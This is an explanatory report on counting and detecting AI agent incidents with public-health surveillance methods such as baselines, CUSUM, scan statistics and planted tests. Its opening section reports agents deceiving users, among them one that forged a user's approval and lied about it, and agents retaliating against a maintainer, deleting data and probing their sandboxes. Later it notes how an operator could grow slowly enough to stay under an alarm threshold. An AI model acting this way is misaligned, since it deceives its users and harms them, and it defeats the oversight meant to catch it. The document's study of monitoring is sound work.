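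A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and images of each remaining post and gave it a score out of 9. The researchers told it to choose the lower score when unsure and to assume an ordinary mistake unless there was good reason not to. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour that was harder to explain as something mundane, though the evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor. The model gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. Merging duplicate reports and removing experiments left 698 incidents.

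No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that one, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When the volunteer who maintained the library turned it down, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. In a more typical case, an agent wrote itself a fake message from the user approving a website's release, released the site, and then claimed the user had sent the message. Most of the harm was small or reversible, but one agent deleted a working system that held two and a half years of students' coursework.

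The count depends heavily on the minimum score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a minimum of 6 would have left only 182. The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts using kappa, a statistic where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts reached 0.70 with each other, and the model reached 0.77 with the experts' combined view. These results are reassuring about the model's judgement, but the 52 posts were chosen to include examples of each behaviour, while fewer than 1 in 200 posts in the real stream qualified. If the model wrongly accepted just 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, that alone would add more than 360 false reports.

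Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. To see whether people were simply discussing the subject more, Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked at two other counts. Posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more discussion can't explain the whole rise. But neither count measures how many agents people were running. If users ran five times as many coding agents in March as in October, incidents could have risen fivefold without any change in how each agent behaved. The researchers accept that heavier use may explain part of the rise, and that users may also have become better at posting good evidence.

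More recent figures show that the size of the increase depends heavily on the month chosen for comparison. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a story from a Chinese technology news site, the Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and had identified 1,664 by 9 August. In the 30 days to 7 August it averaged 11.3 a day, only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The count nearly doubled from June to July, but June had averaged only about 5.3 a day, half the March level, so much of the increase was a return to the spring level.

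The Observatory's researchers caution that their figures are incomplete because they rely on reports on X (The News International, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high*, 2026). The choice of website is perhaps the smaller problem, since they could add others. The larger one is that an incident enters the data only if a user notices it, has a screenshot and wants to share it publicly. A criminal who is using an agent to steal passwords will not post the transcript, and neither will a user who hasn't realized that an agent deceived them. The method is therefore better suited to detecting accidents and clumsy deception than the hazards that worry people most.

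A less obvious problem is that merging duplicate reports can hide separate incidents. One incident can attract hundreds of posts, so the software combines reports that involve the same product and the same type of action within 60 days, if their wording is similar enough. But a faulty release that made one company's agents delete files at a hundred different firms would also produce similar posts about the same product and action. The software might then report one incident, or a few, instead of a hundred. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method can merge separate events. Such an undercount would be a serious error for early warning, because a faulty release is the hazard that group data ought to catch most easily.

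### Incidents in the news

News databases are older and cover many more kinds of harm. Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and most of the reports come from the press. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 109 new entries from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, an increase of 36%. The increase could reflect editors adding entries faster rather than a worsening trend, because the entries are grouped by the date when editors added them, and some describe much earlier events.

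The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger monitor. It uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. This grouping can obscure the number of incidents. When newspapers covered the Loss of Control Observatory's July figures, which included more than 300 incidents, the monitor recorded the story as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). An AI model also labelled the entry and listed "psychological" among the types of harm, although most of the cases involved agents that ignored instructions or misled their users about computer work.

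MIT's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker that uses language models to sort 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause, harm and severity. A company that sells coding agents could use it to set aside deepfake scams and look only at the incidents that concern it. To tell whether those incidents are becoming more common, the company would also need to know how much the agents are being used.

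### Turning counts into rates

Abraham and colleagues, whose work on reporting delays came up earlier, adapt three corrections from public health.

The first correction is for delay. If half of all incidents usually reach a database within two months, then ten reports of events from two months ago suggest that about twenty took place. The correction depends on the type of incident. The self-driving cases took months on average to reach a database, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

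The second correction is for exposure. It divides a count by an exposure denominator, which is the amount of use or the population at risk, to give a rate. Suppose that in January agents carry out 1 million tasks and delete the wrong files in 100 of them. In June they carry out 5 million and delete the wrong files in 300. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 100 per million tasks to 60. If the average task in June also involves twice as many commands, the rate per command has fallen further. A provider has to choose a denominator that matches the hazard. Tasks would suit accidental deletions, while accounts might suit a fraud in which each new account makes a few attempts.

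It is easy to choose the wrong denominator for a group signal. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have gone down as a share of all AI news. Because the denominator is all AI news, a month full of stories about AI companies' share prices would lower that share without making anybody safer.

The third correction is for media attention. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of Google searches for the word to estimate how many reports attention alone would produce, then looked at the remaining reports. This is reasonable when a famous case prompts journalists to look for others. But people may also search more because there are more deepfakes, and then the correction removes part of the real increase. The databases can also generate media attention. Abraham and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database published a blog post about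 deepfake fraud, and four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline that called the finding a study.

Even corrected figures are rarely good enough to support a precise estimate of risk. Abraham and colleagues therefore propose placing each type of incident in one of six phases, in the way that governments spoke of a pandemic as accelerating or declining while the case counts were still unreliable:

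1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has reported an incident, though some may have happened.
2. **Rare occurrence:** incidents are scattered and the rate is very low.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents are growing faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** the rate has settled at a high level.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
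6. **Rare and mitigated:** incidents are infrequent and mild because the controls work.

Each phase suggests a different response, from watching for early signs to compulsory reporting and audits. The phases do not have to come in order, and a harm can return to an earlier one if a safeguard stops working.

Self-driving cars offered a rare chance to test this. Companies that test them in California must report any collision within ten days and the number of miles driven every year. Abraham and colleagues applied the same rules for assigning phases to these official reports and to the incidents that had reached the AI Incident Database through the news. They then compared the resulting phases month by month to see how often they agreed.

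They agreed in 15.3% of the 85 months compared. Chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%, so kappa was

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062,

which is barely better than guessing. The monthly counts themselves had a correlation of only 0.123, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not help much. The news data put 54% of the months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, while the official reports put none there. The researchers also used software to find dates when the level of incidents changed. It found five in the official reports and three in the news data, and only two of them matched.

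The two sources disagree partly because they count different things. Official reports include minor collisions that newspapers wouldn't cover, such as a car scraping a bollard at walking pace. News data may still be useful for other purposes, but they would have badly misled anyone who used them to judge whether self-driving cars were becoming more dangerous. Most types of AI incident have no official count that would reveal such a mistake.

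The mileage figures, which cover December 2020 to November 2024, provide the denominator needed to test whether the cars became safer. The number of incidents in the news stayed roughly flat over that period, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was small enough to be chance (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence of improved safety.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should assign the phases, using the data as one source among several. To illustrate, they read the news reports themselves and picked three turning points in California: the first incident involving the company Waymo in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. They argue that these events explain the changes in risk better than the software did. This is plausible, but they already had the official figures, so the test was not blind. A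 better test would give the news reports to experts who had not seen the official record and compare their answers with it.

Deepfakes are a harder case because nobody knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues substituted the number of stars programmers had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and gave older stars less weight. This is a rough measure because starring a tool is more like bookmarking it than using it. After correcting for the star count and for media attention, they found that risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. The raw count did not surge until 2023, so the correction, if right, would have given months of extra warning. The result held up when they varied their assumptions, but they had no official record to check it against.

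Incident rates are easier to calculate for AI agents than for deepfakes, because the provider knows exactly how many tasks its agents carry out. But usually only the provider knows this number. If providers had to publish it alongside the number of incidents, as California requires self-driving car companies to do with miles and collisions, outsiders could calculate the rate themselves.

### Following the same agents over time

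The most reliable way to get a denominator is to choose in advance which agents to watch. Jiang and Colditz did this in the study of curiosity and probing described earlier. They built 200 agents on nine models, representing each developer according to its estimated share of real use. Every agent finished every task, so the denominator was exactly 3,600 tasks. They used fixed rules to identify curiosity and probing in the logs, and a second AI model and a human reviewer checked the rules.

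A provider that counted probing across all its agents could arrive at the study's overall rate, 18% of tasks, but could not tell from that figure how the probing was distributed. Only 72 of the 200 agents ever probed, each in about nine of its 18 tasks on average. The same overall rate could have come from all 200 agents probing three or four times each. The difference matters in choosing a remedy. If a minority of agents account for all the probing, the provider should find out what they have in common, perhaps the model or the instructions, before it restricts every agent.

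Following each agent also shows whether the curiosity came before the probing, which two separate totals cannot show. Jiang and Colditz estimate that if curiosity causes probing, preventing the curiosity would avoid about a quarter of the probing (95% confidence interval 5% to 38%). A provider could test this by limiting the files that some agents can open.

Their second study followed 106 agents through 20 data-analysis tasks each. The agents gave a wrong or missing answer in 30% of tasks. Agents that habitually inspected the data before choosing a method were less likely to do so, but the rate of inspection fell from 83% in the first ten tasks to 68% in the last ten. When two agents with the same model attempted the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. Grouping the counts by model would therefore hide considerable variation.

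All of these agents worked in a test environment on tasks that researchers chose. Jiang and Colditz say that their results show what the method can estimate, not how agents behave in ordinary use. The studies also included no criminals, so they provide little evidence about misuse.

A provider could instead follow a random sample of its real customers' agents. It would then have to link each agent's records across tasks, which a simple daily count does not require. Each task added to the record would make the agent's owner easier to recognise. But the analysts would need only a code, not a name, as with emergency-room records, and someone else could hold the linkage key.

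## Setting the alarm and counting false alarms

Once a provider has chosen a signal, it has to decide how high the count can go before someone investigates. A low limit wastes analysts' time on coincidences, and a high one lets real problems grow. Health departments have been testing this trade-off for more than twenty years, and most of the results are discouraging.

### Estimating an ordinary day

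A baseline is the level of a signal that analysts expect when nothing unusual is happening. The simplest baseline is a recent average. A common method called C2 calculates the average and standard deviation of seven daily counts. The standard deviation measures how far a typical day is from the average. C2 raises an alarm when today's count is at least three standard deviations above the average. It leaves out the two days before today so that the start of an outbreak does not raise the baseline.

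A week of data can't show that Mondays are always busy or that influenza comes in winter. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) tested a longer baseline on emergency visits in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. It fitted a regression to three years of daily counts, with separate terms for the day of the week, the month, holidays and a steady trend, so the expected count differs between a Monday in January and a Saturday in July.

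An AI provider could do the same with rates per task, which account for growth in use. Suppose its agents usually make 40 blocked login attempts per million tasks, but 48 on Mondays. If they carry out 2.5 million tasks this Monday, the provider should expect 120 blocked attempts. Suppose the actual count is 140, an excess of 20. If the attempts were independent, the standard deviation would be the square root of 120, or about 11, and this Monday's count would be 1.8 standard deviations above the baseline. But one customer may run thousands of agents that all fail in the same way, so real counts probably vary more. If past Monday counts typically differed from their expected counts by 20, then 140 is only one standard deviation above the baseline, which is unremarkable.

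The seasonal correction is harder to copy. Three years of records can show what a normal January looks like, but a provider that changes its models and products every month won't have three Januaries that are comparable. AI use probably varies with some seasons, such as school holidays, but model releases are likely to matter more, because a new model can change overnight what people ask agents to do and how often the agents fail.

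A provider could treat releases much as Jackson and colleagues treated holidays, by adding a term for the days after each one. It would use earlier releases to estimate the usual jump, though monthly releases would give it only a dozen examples a year, and they might not resemble each other. It should also leave known incidents out of the baseline. *Standardization of case definition and development of early-warning model* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) excludes the COVID-19 pandemic from its baseline for respiratory illness in a district of the Chinese city of Ningbo by calculating the long-run average only from 2009 to 2019.

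Another option is to restart the baseline after each release and use only the latest week. A short baseline adapts quickly, but it also adapts to the hazard. If a count grows smoothly by 5% a day, it doubles every two weeks, and each day's count is about 21% above the average of the previous seven days. But the growth also spreads those seven counts apart, so today's count is always about two standard deviations above their average. An alarm set at three standard deviations will never go off, however large the count becomes. C2's two-day gap raises the figure to about 3.2, which is just enough, but growth of 2% a day would still not trigger the alarm, and an operator who knew the rule could choose to grow at that pace.

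The monitoring can also change. *Detecting Changes in Chief Complaint Word Count*, a New York City project, notes that hospitals don't have to tell the health department when they change their record systems. It found earlier evidence that the number of words in the complaint field varied over time and between hospitals. Software picks out cases by searching that field for keywords, so longer notes could produce more cases without more illness. An AI provider has the same problem if it changes the model that summarises conversations. Anthropic's Clio also sorts conversations afresh on each run, so a cluster found today may have no counterpart from yesterday. To have a baseline, a provider would need to keep the groups fixed for weeks at a time and separately count the conversations that fit none of them.

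### Adding up small rises

A rise may be too small to stand out on any one day but obvious over a week. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which comes from factory quality control, keeps a running total of the daily excess:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

- **S_t** is the running total at the end of day t, and **S_(t−1)** is the total from the day before. It starts at zero.
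- **z_t** is the number of standard deviations by which the count on day t exceeds the baseline. It is negative if the count is below the baseline.
- **k** is an allowance subtracted every day, so that ordinary ups and downs do not accumulate.
- **max(0, …)** means that the total never falls below zero. Without it, a quiet month could cancel out a later rise.
- **h** is the level that the total must exceed to raise an alarm.

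With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a count that stays 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to the total each day. The total reaches 4 on day 4, which equals h but does not exceed it, so the alarm comes on day 5. A rule that required a single day at three standard deviations above the baseline would never raise an alarm for this count.

In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) says the best k is half the rise the analyst wants to catch. The usual value of 0.5 therefore suits a rise of one standard deviation. A smaller k catches smaller rises better but reacts more slowly to large ones.

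The choice of h determines how often the method raises an alarm over nothing. SAS, a statistical software company, defines the average run length as the expected number of samples before an alarm. A standard approximation gives these figures for k = 0.5, if each day's z is independent of the last and follows a normal distribution:

| h | Average time between false alarms | Alarm if z stays at 1.5 |
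|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 days | Day 5 |
| 5 | 940 days | Day 6 |
| 7.4 | About 10,000 days | Day 8 |

In theory, a three-day delay makes false alarms about thirty times rarer, which is a good trade. The benefit may be smaller with real counts, because a customer who starts a large job on Monday may still be running it on Thursday, so one harmless event can raise z for days. Yi and colleagues chose k = 0.7 and h = 5 after trying different settings on local records.

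### Scanning for a local excess

A CUSUM on a city's total may miss an outbreak in one neighbourhood. Running a separate test on every neighbourhood, and on every combination of adjacent neighbourhoods, would produce many false alarms. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to search them all at once.

The software tries thousands of overlapping cylinders, each with a circle on the map as its base and a number of days as its height. All of them end today. In New York, the circles had a radius of up to 5 kilometres and the cylinders covered one to seven days. For each cylinder, the software compares the number of cases inside with the number expected. If an area normally has 2% of the city's cases and the city has 300 today, the expected number there is six.

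Among thousands of cylinders, some will look alarming by chance. To account for this, the software takes the last 30 days of cases, shuffles their dates but not their locations, and finds the most unusual cylinder in the shuffled data. It does this 999 times. If the real data contain a stronger cluster than any of the shuffles, a cluster that strong would occur by chance about once in 1,000 daily analyses, or once every 2.7 years. In a trial on past records, the strongest signal by home address came in February 2002, when 63 people from the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan went to hospital with diarrhoea over two days, against 34.7 expected. Cases then rose sharply across the city.

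The scan would suit a provider whose baseline keeps changing. It compares each area's count with that area's usual share of the day's total, so anything that raises every area in proportion cancels out, including the effects of weekday, season and growth in use. For the same reason, it can't detect a faulty release that affects all users equally, and a provider would need an ordinary count for that.

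AI agents can't be usefully placed on a map, but the method only needs some measure of which groups are close to each other. Costa and Kulldorff (2014), in *Maximum linkage space-time permutation scan statistics for disease outbreak detection*, replaced the circles with a graph of links between neighbouring areas, so that a cluster could follow a road. A provider could link groups of agents that run the same model version, connect to the same outside software or read the same shared files. The scan might then show that agents connected to one accounting program had twice their usual share of deleted files this week, although total deletions had barely changed. Clio's embeddings could also be used to measure closeness.

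The scan's results depend heavily on which links the provider chooses. A bad habit that spreads through shared files would form a tight cluster on a map of shared files but might be scattered across a map of topics. The provider could scan several maps, but each extra map brings more false alarms, because the shuffling corrects for the many cylinders on one map but not for the number of maps.

Missing data can also look like an outbreak. When Kulldorff and colleagues first ran the scan in New York, several highly significant signals turned out to come from hospitals that had sent incomplete records. If one region's AI logs were missing, every other region's share of the total would rise.

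### Tests with invented outbreaks

Bioterrorist attacks are too rare to provide enough test data, so researchers add simulated outbreaks to real records. In *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (2006), Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues simulated the release of anthrax spores near Norfolk, Virginia. Their model estimated how the spores would spread through the air, who would be infected based on where they lived, and when each patient would see a doctor and have a blood test. They ran it 1,000 times for each of three release sizes and added the resulting visits to real clinic records from 2003. They then used a forecasting model to predict each day's respiratory visits and a cumulative sum (CUSUM) to add up the forecast errors.

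Surveillance should be compared with ordinary medicine. In the simulation, a hospital laboratory identified anthrax in a patient's blood an average of 3.7 to 4.1 days after the release, without surveillance.

| Spores released | Average number infected | Detected, with a false alarm every 10 days | Detected before the laboratory | Detected, with a false alarm every 40 days | Detected before the laboratory |
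|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 49,000 | 100% | 59% | 98% | 28% |
| 0.1 kg | 31,000 | 99% | 55% | 95% | 24% |
| 0.01 kg | 15,000 | 94% | 51% | 82% | 19% |

The share of outbreaks detected overstates how useful the system was. That share was high at both settings, but at the stricter one, doctors had already found most of the outbreaks the system detected. Cutting false alarms from one every 10 days to one every 40 reduced the average time gained from about a day to about eight hours. Some health departments routinely wait a day for a second alarm before they act, which could use up all the time gained. Larger releases did not increase the average time gained, partly because hospitals found those sooner too.

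Buckeridge and colleagues point out that anthrax may be the worst case for this kind of monitoring, because a routine blood test identifies it conclusively. Even so, an AI provider should judge its system by lead time, the time between the alarm and when someone would otherwise have noticed the harm.

Jackson and colleagues tested six methods on 310 simulated outbreaks, which varied in shape, lasted 1 to 32 days and each added 5 to 50 cases in total. They added each outbreak to four real sets of daily counts from 2004, on 183 different starting dates, and set every method to raise one alarm per 100 days on the unaltered data. C1, a simpler relative of C2, detected 34% of the outbreaks, C2 detected 39%, and the regression with weekday and month terms detected the most, at 54%.

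The regression detected outbreaks much more often when the baseline was small. It detected 85% of them in a signal that averaged two cases a day, but only 28% in one that averaged 60. When 35 extra patients arrived on a single day, doubling an average count of 35, it detected the increase 84% of the time. With 20 extra patients, the rate fell to 46%. An AI provider will often be able to choose between one large count and many small ones, and these results suggest that small ones are better until the number of tests becomes a problem.

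In the study, outbreaks that lasted 32 days sometimes seemed easier to detect than shorter ones of the same size. Jackson and colleagues explain that a method that raises a false alarm every 100 days on average will sometimes raise one during a long outbreak. The chance of at least one false alarm in 32 days is about 28%, and an analyst would count it as a detection even though the outbreak hadn't triggered it.

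New York City's health department repeated the exercise on its own data with even smaller outbreaks. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (Mathes, Lall and colleagues, 2017) compared six methods for citywide counts and four that used location. With a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days, the best citywide method detected 19% of the outbreaks, and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 detected fewer than 2%. The best method that used location detected 3%. For every method, fewer than 7% of alarms were real. The test was severe because the average outbreak added only about 2% to 5% to the daily count. Still, the results show that a mathematically attractive method can fail on real data, so a provider should try several on its own logs before trusting any.

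### Experience in the field

New York had by then been following up real alarms for years. In *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, Balter, Weiss and colleagues reviewed the 236 alarms for vomiting and diarrhoea between November 2001 and August 2004. Of these, 98 were citywide and 138 were local. Three-quarters of the citywide alarms came during the annual outbreaks of norovirus and rotavirus, and one rise after the 2003 blackout probably reflected real illness. Staff could not connect any of the local alarms to an outbreak, but some may have been real, because staff wrote up only 20 investigations and emergency departments rarely test for the cause of diarrhoea.

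During the same period the department investigated 49 outbreaks that it had learned about in other ways, none of which its alarm system had detected. In 36, few or no patients had gone to an emergency department, so no threshold would have helped. In another, 65 children from one school went to a hospital that did not yet send its data. Balter and colleagues later obtained the records and ran the usual tests on them. The strongest result was six diarrhoea cases in the school's postcode against 0.2 expected. This was statistically significant but would have ranked only 25th among the 138 local alarms, so the department would probably have ignored it.

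A separate analysis of children aged 5 to 17 gave a stronger signal. But nobody knew beforehand that the next outbreak would be in a school, and running the tests for four age groups and three combinations of symptoms would have added 296 alarms a year.

The Solomon Islands, a Pacific country of about 650,000 people, has a much simpler system, in which ten hospitals and clinics report five syndromes every week. Craig, Joshua and colleagues (2018), in *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting*, added simulated outbreaks to the system's real counts. The system typically detected 12% of outbreaks that raised visits by half and 41% of those that tripled them, with a false-alert rate of about 11%. The researchers also interviewed 34 people who ran or used the system and found that they valued it highly. One manager found it most useful "during big outbreaks", for seeing trends and where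 cases were increasing, which is a real benefit but comes after the outbreak is already known.

The space-time scan worked better for severe illness in the Netherlands. Van den Wijngaard, van Asten and colleagues (2010), in *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections*, ran it on hospital admissions for pneumonia and similar infections from 1999 to 2006. It found 35 clusters, about five a year, which is few enough to investigate. The clusters included both of the large outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease that the researchers had chosen as a test. Daily scans would have detected one of these outbreaks two days before the national alert and the other three days after it. Another 21 clusters coincided with influenza or a common childhood virus, and 11 had no clear explanation. The remaining cluster was a clerical error, in which a hospital patient with a fungal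 infection appeared in the register under 28 different identifiers.

The Dutch data covered most of the country's hospitals, and hospital admissions for pneumonia are a much less noisy signal than cases of upset stomach. For AI agents, counting successful deletions of a customer's database would probably work better than counting every odd command, but the warning would come later.

Simulated outbreaks may make a surveillance system look better than it is, because the model decides when patients see a doctor, while real patients often stay at home. Hyllestad, Amato and colleagues (2021) reviewed 18 studies of contaminated drinking water in *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks*. Where studies of past events reported a detection rate, it was below 50%. They report rates above 70% for the simulations, though one simulation's rate ranged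 from 24% to 77%.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when real events are rare. Suppose a provider sorts its agents' activity into 1,000 clusters and tests each one every day. A real event occurs once every 100 days and shows up in one cluster for one day. The test detects 80% of real events and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary clusters.

In 100 days the provider runs 100,000 tests. They produce about 1,000 false alarms, or 10 a day, and on average 0.8 real ones. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that turn out to be real, is

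0.8 / (0.8 + 1,000) ≈ 0.08%.

Now suppose the provider raises the threshold until only 1 ordinary cluster in 10,000 gives a false alarm, and detection falls to 50% as a result. It now gets 10 false alarms in 100 days and 0.5 real ones, so the positive predictive value is

0.5 / (0.5 + 10) ≈ 5%.

The stricter test is about sixty times better by this measure but misses half of the real events. Neither test would be a comfortable basis for opening account records. If every cluster contained 20 accounts and the provider examined them all after each alarm, it would search about 25,000 uninvolved accounts for each real event caught with the first test, and about 400 with the second.

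The share of alarms that are real depends on how common the hazard is. If real events came every 10 days instead of every 100, a third of the stricter test's alarms would be real. Accidents and spam may well be that frequent, but attempts to build a biological weapon are presumably much rarer, so the same threshold could be sensible for spam and nearly useless for weapons.

A provider can also require a second piece of evidence. If two signals each detect 80% of events and each give false alarms 1% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, requiring both gives the same 1-in-10,000 false-alarm rate but still catches 64% of events, which is better than raising the threshold on one signal. Yi and colleagues built a similar system in Ningbo, with a green warning when at least one of four statistical methods raised an alarm and a red one when all four did. Requiring at least three methods gave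 the best overall performance. However, all four methods used data from the same visits, so a change in how doctors recorded symptoms could have caused errors in all of them at once. For an AI provider, a rise in customer complaints would add more evidence to an alarm from the logs than a second calculation on the same logs.

### Planting test signals

If one real event occurs every 100 days, a provider would have to wait about eight years to see 30 and learn how many its system catches. It can find out much sooner by planting test events.

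The easiest way to test an alarm is to add invented events to a copy of the real counts and run the usual software on it. *Evaluation of sliding baseline methods for spatial estimation for cluster detection* describes a tool that does this. The user sets the number, timing and location of the extra cases, and the tool repeats the test from different starting dates. In *How to select a proper early warning threshold*, researchers in Shanghai checked the thresholds of China's national alert system by inserting 288 simulated outbreaks into data from 2015. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* describes running the software twice, with and without the extra cases, and counting an alarm only if it appears in the run with them and not in the run without them. This avoids counting alarms that would have gone off anyway as successes.

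A test on copied counts assumes that the events would have reached the counts. In New York, two of the missed outbreaks went undetected because staff had entered the patients under a group label such as "school incident", which the software did not recognise as a symptom. To find faults like this, a provider has to plant the behaviour rather than add events to the counts. Its staff could open ordinary-looking accounts and have agents carry out harmless imitations of a hazard, for instance by trying to log in to dummy systems that the provider owns. This activity would pass through the same logging, clustering and thresholds as everyone else's. Someone outside the monitoring team would keep the list of planted accounts, so that analysts would not know which alarms were tests but no test would be treated as an attack.

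Airports do this with luggage. The US Transportation Security Administration's page *Covert Testing* describes software that superimposes images of bombs on X-rays of real carry-on bags, at random and at any time of day. The agency regularly adds new threats to a library of tens of thousands of images. In 2016, however, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some airports had not reported their results from these tests as required, and the agency itself judged the pass rates from another covert test to be unreliable.

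If a provider plants 30 events and detects 24, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%. It also learns how long each alarm took. To learn what share of its ordinary alarms are real, it has to follow up a sample of them, because that share depends on how often real events happen, which the test does not measure.

Planted tests also cover only the hazards that somebody thought to imitate. From January to June 2026, actors pretending to have bird flu symptoms walked unannounced into emergency departments and clinics in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff both masked and isolated the actor in 44 of 73 visits, or 60%. The drills tested staff rather than a statistical alarm, but an AI provider might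 share a weakness they found. The actors played patients who had handled a dying duck in Central Park and hadn't travelled. Staff asked about recent travel in 80% of the visits, but at the initial screening they asked about sick or dead animals in only 10%.

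## Deciding when an alarm justifies identifying anyone

Most alarms turn out to be false, so a provider needs an escalation trigger, a stated condition that an alarm must meet before the provider moves to the identification stage and opens account records. The provider should write the trigger in advance, because a frightening chart or an upcoming product launch can sway people's judgment about whether to look further.

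A sensible trigger for AI agents would require all of the following:

1. A second source confirms the signal.
2. The possible harm is severe.
3. Measures that apply to every user would not be enough.
4. Knowing who is responsible would allow somebody to do something useful.
5. A named person makes the decision and records the reasons.

Suppose a provider notices that agents in one cluster are trying to log in to the control systems of water companies. If two water companies complain of the same attempts, the provider has its second source of evidence, and the harm could be severe. But the provider may be able to block such logins for all its agents within the hour. If the block works, whether to identify anyone depends on whether the operator is likely to try again with another company's agents, and whether the police or the water companies could use the operator's name to prevent that.

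### Alarms that need no identification

London's polio response in 2022 did not meet the third condition, because officials could offer a booster to a whole age group without knowing who was infected. Finding the infected people would also have been very hard. Most people who catch polio have no reason to see a doctor, so investigators would have needed stool samples from a large part of the city. Even if they had found everyone who was shedding the virus that week, the next infected traveller would still have put unvaccinated children at risk. The virus later disappeared from the sewage samples, as it would after a successful campaign, but there was no comparable city without boosters to show whether the campaign was the cause.

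Other findings from the same sewage would need a different response. UKHSA uses its norovirus results to help predict the winter pressure on hospitals, which doesn't require identifying anyone. Its targets for the coming year include Lassa fever and MERS, a severe respiratory disease. Officials have no widely available vaccine against either disease to offer a whole city, so after a positive sample they would probably have to look for the patient. A provider should likewise write a separate trigger for each hazard.

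For AI agents, the simplest measure that applies to everyone is to fix the model, as when a provider withdraws a faulty release. A provider can also slow a feature down, for example by limiting how many unfamiliar systems any agent may contact in an hour. Most customers would never notice this limit, but it would badly hamper anyone guessing passwords.

The third option is to tighten a safeguard. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker obtained the weapons, even if the information is available elsewhere online. The limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", but people can still ask how an attack affected its victims or how to recognise warning signs.

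These limits mean OpenAI doesn't have to work out which users are dangerous. But while a polio booster benefits the child who receives it, a refusal does nothing for a historian or crime reporter with a good reason to ask, and someone planning an attack can look elsewhere. A new safeguard that wrongly refuses 10,000 people may do more harm in total than carefully reviewing 20 accounts, even though each refusal is a much smaller wrong. A provider should therefore estimate a measure's total harm to everyone it affects before assuming that it is the gentler choice.

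A rule that applies to only some users can also lead to identification. OpenAI's new rules stop ChatGPT from giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if the question looks harmless. Software estimates who is under 18 from signals such as behaviour. It will mistake some adults for teenagers, and they will have to confirm their age through Persona, an age-verification company, to lift the restrictions.

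OpenAI also announced a measure between the two stages. If a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat automatically, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Software can end a chat without staff reading it or learning who the user is.

### Triggers on two campuses

Some of the clearest escalation triggers come from American universities during the COVID-19 pandemic. A university could test the sewage from one dormitory and then test the students who lived there.

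Louisiana State University sampled 26 places a week, including every dormitory. Arbuthnot, Christofferson and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of Multi-level Interventions to Mitigate Risk of SARS-CoV-2 Delta Variant*, explain that each sampling point typically served 250 to 500 students. The university wanted to know when more than 2% of a dormitory's residents were infected and shedding the virus, which meant 5 to 10 people at most sampling points. When a sample exceeded 90,000 genome units (copies of the virus's genetic material) per litre, a medical team immediately went to the dormitory and tested all residents, vaccinated or not, usually door to door.

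The trigger went off seven times in the 2020–21 academic year and four times in the part of 2021–22 that the paper covers. The team found infected students after five of the first seven alarms and three of the next four. That is eight out of eleven, or 73%, but with so few alarms the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 43% to 90%. In 2021–22 the programme identified 49 students, many of whom had no symptoms. Each time the university separated these students from the other residents, the next week's sample was well below the trigger.

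The trigger's weak point is the origin of the 90,000 figure, which was the average level at Baton Rouge's large treatment plants during the city's second COVID-19 surge, in the summer of 2020. Although the trigger is explicit, nobody appears to have derived it from dormitories where 2% of residents were known to be infected. Arbuthnot and colleagues consider it suitably cautious, partly because the campus samples came from early in the day, when students shed more virus. The team also went door to door only after an alarm, so readers can't tell from the results how many dormitories passed 2% without setting one off.

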